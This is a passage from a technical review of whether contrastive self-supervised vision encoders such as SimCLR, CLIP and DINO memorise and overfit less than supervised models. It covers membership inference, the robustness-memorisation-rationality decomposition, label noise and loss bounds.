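| Moderate noise on caption vectors (CLIP) | CLIPMem 0.438 → 0.417 | Probe 63.1% → 65.3% | Every pair becomes harder to match exactly |
| Larger encoder (CLIP) | CLIPMem 0.438 → 0.457 | Probe 63.1% → 67.0% | The network has more weights |
| Separate, noisy batches for the top 5% (AudioCLIP) | MultiMem 0.332 → 0.262 | Retrieval 36.9% → 43.3% | These samples stop serving as negatives for the rest |
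| Temperature outside a narrow band (SimCLR) | Déjà vu memorisation falls sharply | Probe roughly unchanged | The loss weights similarities differently |

Wang, Kaleem and colleagues also penalised the MAE encoder for giving similar vectors to two views of the same image. Both SSLMem and accuracy fell, but the penalty applied to useful similarities as well as memorised ones, which alone might explain the drop in accuracy.

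In the CLIP results, the apparent relationship between memorisation and accuracy changed sign depending on what was varied. More captions reduced memorisation and improved accuracy, while a larger encoder increased both. Hiding some of the words in captions also reduces déjà vu memorisation. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes the resulting loss of performance as not severe, while *Captured by Captions* emphasises that performance does fall.

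The temperature result is the strongest evidence against the claim that memorisation is essential, at least for linking backgrounds to objects. SimCLR could memorise much less with little effect on linear-probe accuracy. But average accuracy over all of ImageNet could hide a loss on rare kinds of images, where memorisation would be most likely to help.

A more direct test would add two groups of image-caption pairs to a CLIP training set, one with shuffled captions and one with correct captions for rare subjects. The experimenter would select pairs with equal CLIPMem scores from both groups, then retrain without each group in turn and measure accuracy on common and rare subjects separately. If only the rare, correctly captioned pairs improve accuracy, the harm comes from the wrong captions rather than from memorisation itself.

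## Direct comparisons with supervised training

Comparing the gaps between training and held-out loss is not a reliable way to test whether contrastive training overfits less than training with labels, because the contrastive and supervised losses are on different scales. A classifier for CIFAR-10 picks one of 10 classes, so guessing gives it a loss of log 10 = 2.30. A SimCLR network with batches of 256 images picks a partner out of 511 candidates, so guessing gives it a loss of log 511 = 6.24. The temperature and the random alterations to the images usually differ too.

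When a supervised classifier is tested on a new photograph of a ship, it has already trained on thousands of ships. In contrastive training, each image is its own class, so a held-out photograph belongs to a class with no training examples. The gaps between training and held-out loss therefore can't be compared directly across the two methods, even if both are 0.5.

Researchers have instead compared the two kinds of network on measures that apply to both, such as how often they recognise an image or how well a classifier built on them performs.

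### How evenly hard the images are

Sadrtdinov, Chirkova and Lobacheva (2021), in *On the Memorization Properties of Contrastive Learning*, compared SimCLR with ordinary supervised training and with training on random labels. Random labels have nothing to do with the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising. For each method, they trained 30 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and recorded, at each epoch, what share of the networks recognised each training image. A classifier recognises an image if it gives the right label, and a SimCLR network does so if it picks out the other augmented view of the same image.

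If all images were equally hard, the share of networks recognising each image would differ only by chance. When the average share is one half, about 96% of the images would each be recognised by between 10 and 20 of the 30 networks. With supervised training, the images differed far more than this. Nearly all the networks recognised certain images early on, and others only late or never. With SimCLR, as with random labels, the images were much closer to equally hard. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest that this is because a SimCLR network has to remember each training image separately, as a network trained on random labels does.

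SimCLR networks learned to recognise most images early in training and then improved slowly, as supervised networks did, while networks trained on random labels started low and improved steadily. The fast early progress suggests that SimCLR learned features that work for many images at once. It also placed images of the same CIFAR-10 class close together, although it was trained without labels.

The resemblance to random labels disappears when the alterations are fixed. In the first comparison, each image's share was an average over ten random alterations. When Sadrtdinov and colleagues instead used a single pair of views for each image, the distribution for SimCLR looked like the one for supervised training. Most pairs were either very easy or very hard. For instance, two overlapping crops of a ship's hull are easy to match, while a crop of the mast and a crop of the water are hard to match.

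If half of each image's possible pairs were easy for every network and the other half impossible, using one fixed pair per image would make each image's share of successes either 0 or 1. Averaged over ten pairs, 98% of the shares would lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so the images would look similarly difficult. Keeping the alteration fixed made little difference to the supervised networks, presumably because how hard an object is to name depends mostly on the photograph.

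So the images may be evenly hard for SimCLR because each has both easy and hard views, not because the network memorises them one by one. The experiment also used only training images, so it cannot show overfitting directly. Repeating the count on test images would help, because if the networks found the partners of training images more often under the same conditions, the difference would be due to having trained on them.

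### Membership inference through a classifier

*Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning* (He and Zhang, 2021) compares how well a tester can identify the training images of contrastive and supervised models. The contrastive model is a frozen SimCLR encoder with a linear classifier on top. The supervised model is a network of the same type trained from scratch with labels. The tester sees only each model's two highest class probabilities and whether its prediction is correct.

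The table shows two of their comparisons. The last row, calculated from the row above it, gives the accuracy of a tester who labels every correctly classified image a member and every other image a non-member. The tester's true-positive rate is the training accuracy and the false-positive rate is the test accuracy, so the tester's accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between them.

| | Contrastive | Supervised |
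|---|---|---|
| Membership inference, STL-10, ResNet-50 | 62.0% | 81.0% |
| Membership inference, CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 62.5% | 93.1% |
| Training minus test accuracy, CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 24.9 points | 67.8 points |
| Membership inference from correctness alone, same models | 62.5% | 83.9% |

On CIFAR-100, class probabilities told the tester nothing more about the contrastive model's training examples than correct and incorrect answers did, but they added about nine points for the supervised model. The supervised model's confidence therefore also helped identify its training examples.

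He and Zhang conclude that contrastive models are less prone to overfitting. However, they pretrained each contrastive encoder on STL-10's 100,000 unlabelled images, while the supervised networks had only the target training set. For STL-10, that set contained 3,250 images, a quarter of the 13,000 labelled ones. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on so few images will overfit badly with almost any method. Starting the supervised network from the same pretrained encoder would show how much of the difference comes from the additional data.

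These low accuracies seem to conflict with EncoderMI's much higher ones on contrastive encoders. The main difference is that EncoderMI uses the encoder's own outputs, while He and Zhang's tests use only the output of a linear classifier. Memorisation might move two views of a gull closer together but hardly change the classifier's output, because both views may already have been well inside the region it labels "bird". Liu and colleagues found that membership tests designed for classifiers did little better than guessing when applied to an encoder. Their encoders also trained on the members for 16 times as many epochs as He and Zhang's, so they had probably memorised more.

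In another experiment, He and Zhang trained models to classify faces by gender, then tried to predict race from the encoder's output. With a ResNet-18, they were right 70.1% of the time for the contrastive encoder and 42.2% for the supervised one. Always guessing the most common group would be right 42.1% of the time, so the supervised encoder's output was almost no help in predicting race. The result shows that a contrastive encoder can hold a lot of information that the classifier's task does not need. It is not evidence of memorisation, because they tested on faces that the encoders had not trained on.

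### Robustness, memorisation and rationality

In *For Self-Supervised Learning, Rationality Implies Generalization, Provably* (2020), Bansal, Kaplun and Barak study the same two-stage design, in which an encoder trains without labels and a simple classifier then trains on its outputs with labels. They ask why the classifier's accuracy is often so similar on training and test images, even though both stages use the same training images and the encoder is large enough to memorise them.

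Their method is to train the classifier a second time with some wrong labels. Each label has a probability η, usually 5%, of being replaced by a random one. They then measure four accuracies, always against the true labels:

- *Train* is the accuracy on the training images when the labels are clean.
- *Test* is the accuracy on test images when the labels are clean.
- *Train(η)* is the accuracy on the training images after training with some wrong labels.
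- *Wrong(η)* is the accuracy of that second classifier on just the images that had wrong labels.

Adding and subtracting the last two splits the difference between training and test accuracy into three parts:

$$
\text{Train}-\text{Test} = \underbrace{\text{Train}-\text{Train}(\eta)}_{\text{robustness}} + \underbrace{\text{Train}(\eta)-\text{Wrong}(\eta)}_{\text{memorisation}} + \underbrace{\text{Wrong}(\eta)-\text{Test}}_{\text{rationality}}
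$$

The robustness gap is the total harm from the wrong labels. The memorisation gap is large if the classifier learns the wrong labels, because it then does much worse on those images than on the rest. The rationality gap is positive if the classifier does better on images with wrong labels than on images it has never seen. Bansal and colleagues consider this irrational, since a wrong label should be no better than none. They count any negative gap as zero, so the sum of the three is an upper bound on the difference.

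The four accuracies for a SimCLR ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 follow from the published gaps. Training accuracy was 93.97%, compared with 93.75% with 5% noise and 92.97% on the images with wrong labels. Test accuracy was 92.00%. The successive gaps are 0.22, 0.78 and 0.97 points, which add up to 1.97.

The table compares this with two other contrastive encoders and a supervised network. The supervised row is calculated by assuming that the network fits every label it is given and has 86% test accuracy, the figure Bansal and colleagues quote for a standard network trained without random alterations.

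| Model | Robustness | Memorisation | Rationality | Sum | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| MoCo v2, CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 2.96 | 0 | 3.26 | 2.72 |
| SimCLR, ImageNet | 1.22 | 7.73 | 2.13 | 11.07 | 11.07 |
| Supervised, CIFAR-10 | 4.5 | 95.5 | 0 | 100 | 14 |

The supervised network misclassifies every wrongly labelled image because it reproduces the wrong label. Its memorisation gap is therefore very large, although its test accuracy is only 14 points below its training accuracy. The split is useful almost exclusively for classifiers that cannot fit all their labels.

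### Why the encoder drops out of the bound

Bansal and colleagues prove an upper bound on the memorisation gap, as a fraction between 0 and 1:

$$
\text{memorisation gap} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{C}{2n}}
$$

Here n is the number of training images and C measures how much information the classifier's predictions carry about the errors in the labels. The encoder does not appear because it trains without labels. After the encoder is trained, someone could choose at random which labels to corrupt, so the encoder cannot depend on that choice. Only the classifier can store information about the errors, so C cannot exceed the amount of information needed to describe the classifier.

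The errors in different labels are independent, so the classifier has to divide its capacity among them, and on average its answer for one image contains at most C/n of information about whether that image's label is wrong. By Pinsker's inequality, if this information is close to zero, the classifier's accuracy on images with wrong labels must be close to its accuracy on all images.

Counting the classifier's weights gives a bound too loose to be useful. A linear classifier with 2,048 inputs and 10 classes has 20,490 weights. At one bit per weight, the bound for CIFAR-10 is about 750 percentage points, although the gap cannot exceed 100. Bansal and colleagues therefore estimate C by repeating the noisy training 20 times. For the SimCLR encoder, this gives a bound of 15.75 points, which corresponds to less than ten bits of information about the errors. This bound does limit the gap, but it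 is still far above the measured 0.78 points.

On ImageNet the bound is between 47 and 48 points for the two encoders tested. The linear classifier is no longer small, with about two million weights (2,048 inputs times 1,000 classes) for 1.3 million images. This may explain why the memorisation gap for SimCLR was ten times as large as on CIFAR-10. Training the classifier on ten altered copies of each image reduced the gap from 7.31 to 0.68 points for a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLRv2, a later version of SimCLR.

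None of this prevents the encoder from overfitting. Bansal and colleagues describe an encoder that gives excellent vectors for its training images and a vector of zeros for anything else, like the look-up encoder with its default vector. A linear classifier on top would do well on training images, even those with wrong labels, so its memorisation gap would be small, but it could only guess on test images. If it got 93% of the wrongly labelled images and 10% of the test images right, the rationality gap would be 83 points.

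Memorisation by the encoder therefore counts towards the "rationality" gap rather than the "memorisation" gap. In the SimCLR example, the encoder had trained on the images with wrong labels but not on the test images. Its classifier still did 0.97 points better on the wrongly labelled images, which suggests that training the encoder on them helped slightly. A second SimCLR ResNet-50, with a test accuracy of 84.94%, had a rationality gap of 0.01. The better encoder may have trained for longer, since the listed settings include runs of 200 and 600 epochs, but two encoders are too few to show a trend.

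Bansal and colleagues also prove that when the rationality gap is positive, accuracy on new images can be improved. To classify a new image, one could add it to the training set with a random label, retrain the whole model and use the label it then predicts for that image. Accuracy on new images would then approach Wrong(η). They offer this procedure as a proof of concept because it would require a full training run for every prediction.

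### Wrong labels and random labels

When Bansal and colleagues replaced all the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, a linear classifier on a SimCLR encoder fitted only 22% of them, where guessing would give 10%. A supervised network can fit 100%. But the two differ both in how they were trained and in how many weights they can adjust to the random labels, which is millions for the supervised network and only about 20,000 for the linear classifier. To isolate the effect of contrastive training, one would freeze a supervised encoder too and fit a linear classifier on it with new random labels.

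Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, explain the effect by the structure of the encoder's output. They stack the output vectors of all n training images into a matrix, whose singular values measure how strongly the vectors vary in different directions. Under the paper's assumptions, the matrix has one large singular value for each sub-class (apples and oranges within fruit, for example), the other singular values are small, and the true labels line up with the directions of the large ones.

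A linear classifier trained with squared error and a penalty β on large weights reproduces a fraction s²/(s² + β) of the part of the labels along a direction with singular value s. With β = 0.1, this fraction is 91% for s = 1 and 9% for s = 0.1. The classifier therefore learns most of the true labels, which lie mostly along directions with large singular values. Random label errors spread evenly over as many directions as there are images, so with 50,000 images and 10 sub-classes, only 0.02% of the noise lies along the ten directions with large singular values.

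This explains part of the advantage, but any frozen encoder would have much of it. A linear layer on 2,048 features can reproduce at most 2,048/50,000 of such noise, or about 4%, even with no penalty and regardless of the singular values. The theory also assumes an encoder that minimises the contrastive loss over all the data the source could produce, which rules out overfitting by the encoder. And it assumes that images of the same sub-class share views about equally often, which excludes the unusual photographs that encoders tend to memorise.

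Yi, Liu and colleagues (2022) come closer to a controlled comparison in *On Learning Contrastive Representations for Learning with Noisy Labels*. They trained one encoder with a contrastive loss and another with the usual classification loss, both on clean CIFAR-10 labels. They froze both encoders and trained a linear layer on each with noisy labels. The layer on the contrastive encoder learned fewer of the wrong labels and did better on test images. The linear layers were the same size, so the encoders must account for the difference. However, this contrastive loss used labels to choose its positive pairs and had no negatives. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of loss matters, but not that training without labels makes a difference.

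Yi and colleagues also found that the linear layers matched fewer of the wrong labels as training continued, whereas deep networks usually match more. They attribute this to size, since their linear layer has about 0.1 weights per training image, compared with about 220 for the deep networks in earlier studies.

The protection weakens once the encoder can change. Xue and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned a whole contrastive network on noisy labels, it did better than a randomly initialised one at first but eventually overfitted the noise. Starting from a contrastive network can still improve accuracy. Ghosh and Lan (2021) report in *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise* that ordinary classification training from this starting point beat the best semi-supervised method by more than 50% under heavy noise. Xue and colleagues combined contrastive pretraining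 with training methods designed for noisy labels, and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 27.18% when 80% of the labels were noisy.

### What each kind of encoder memorises

The experiments with classifiers leave open how much the encoders themselves memorise. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues applied SSLMem, which measures how much training on an image brings its views together, to a supervised ResNet-50 after removing its classification layer. They compared it with a ResNet-50 trained by DINO, which is self-supervised but uses no negatives:

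| Training on CIFAR-10 | SSLMem | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 100 epochs | 0.398 | 90.1% |
| DINO, 100 epochs | 0.314 | 69.1% |
| DINO, 300 epochs | 0.327 | 75.4% |
| Supervised, 10 epochs | 0.327 | 75.2% |

The supervised encoder had memorised more than the self-supervised one after the same number of epochs, but their memorisation scores were equal at about the same accuracy. Supervised training reached that accuracy in a thirtieth of the epochs, so the result depends on whether the comparison fixes training time or accuracy. Normalising the scores could also hide a difference in the overall size of the memorisation effect.

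Supervised and self-supervised models memorise partly different images. When Wang, Kaleem and colleagues ranked images by SSLMem, the rankings for SimCLR and supervised training had only 55% of image pairs in the same order, compared with at least 60% for any two of the self-supervised methods.

Wrong labels are one likely reason that the supervised ranking disagrees with SimCLR's. A typical photograph of a cat labelled "dog" is hard for a classifier, which can match the label only by memorising the photograph. SimCLR never sees the label, so for SimCLR the photograph is as easy as any other photograph of a cat. Noise in the supervised scores may be another reason. The rankings from supervised training for 10 and for 100 epochs agreed on only 57% of pairs, so the supervised ranking is less stable than the self-supervised ones, and some of its disagreement with SimCLR may be unrelated to the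 labels.

Which images count as most memorised also depends on whether memorisation is measured in the encoder or the classifier. On one pair of supervised networks, Wang, Kaleem and colleagues compared SSLMem, which uses the encoder, with an older measure based on how much training on an image changes the classifier's class probabilities. Of the 200 images each measure ranked highest, 44% were the same. Chance would give 4%, so the measures are clearly related, even though most of their highest-ranked images differed.

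### A supervised loss that is almost the same

Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, put a self-supervised and a supervised loss on the same scale. They start from the decoupled loss, which leaves the positive pair out of the denominator, and compare each anchor with all other images in the dataset. Their supervised version uses labels only to remove images of the anchor's own class from the negatives. The positive pair is still two views of the same image.

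Removing terms from the denominator can only lower the loss, so the supervised loss is never higher. To limit the difference, they use the fact that cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1. Without a temperature, each term that the labels remove is at most e, and each term that remains is at least 1/e. With C equally common classes, there is one removed term for every C − 1 that remain, so

$$
0 \;\le\; \text{self-supervised loss} - \text{supervised loss} \;\le\; \log\Big(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\Big)
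$$

The limit on the difference between the two losses is 0.60 for 10 classes, 0.07 for 100 and 0.007 for 1,000. It holds for any encoder and any data, including both training and held-out images. For a given encoder with 100 classes, the generalisation gaps in the two losses can therefore differ by at most 0.07. Luthra and colleagues tracked both losses during training and found that they moved closely together on training and test data.

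The result depends on the loss having no temperature. With a temperature τ, the same argument gives e^(2/τ) in place of e². At τ = 0.1, the limit for 1,000 classes is about 13, which is too large to be useful. Suppose there are 100 classes, and the anchor has a similarity of 0.5 to images of its own class and 0 to all others. The two losses differ by only 0.02 without a temperature, but by 0.92 at a temperature of 0.1, because the 1% of images in the anchor's class then make up more than half of the denominator.

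The result also doesn't explain why contrastive encoders learn the true classes. The bound doesn't depend on which image has which label, so the self-supervised loss is as close to a supervised loss with random labels as to one with the true labels. This is compatible with Sadrtdinov and colleagues' comparison with random-label training. The explanation must lie elsewhere, for instance in overlapping views or the structure of the network.

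Two encoders can also have similar losses and arrange images very differently. Luthra and colleagues prove that the best encoder for the supervised loss, given enough dimensions, maps all images of a class to one point. The self-supervised loss cannot lead to this, because it doesn't use class labels. In their experiments, an encoder trained with the self-supervised loss reached almost as low a supervised loss as one trained on it directly. But on CIFAR-10, linear classifiers trained on 100 labelled images per class were 86.3% accurate with the self-supervised encoder and 95.6% accurate with the supervised one. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies were 61.7% and 73.7%.

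### What "overfits less" means

The evidence that contrastive learning overfits less is strongest when a linear classifier is trained on a frozen encoder. The classifier's accuracy is often similar on training and test images, and it fits few of the wrong labels in its training data. This is largely because the labels affect only the classifier, which is a small part of the model. The same would be true with other frozen encoders.

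For the encoder, the claim holds at equal training time but not at equal accuracy, and the evidence for this is a single comparison with DINO. A hospital that publishes its encoder exposes it to privacy tests like EncoderMI, which try to infer whether a given scan was in the training data. The hospital may reveal little about which scans it trained on if outsiders see only a classifier's diagnoses.

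The claim remains untested for the loss. Luthra and colleagues' two losses would allow a fair test. Two encoders would use the same network, images, alterations, batch size and temperature, and differ only in whether training uses labels to remove negatives. The experimenter would score both encoders with both losses on training and held-out images, then compare the gaps between training and held-out loss at equal epochs and again at equal accuracy.
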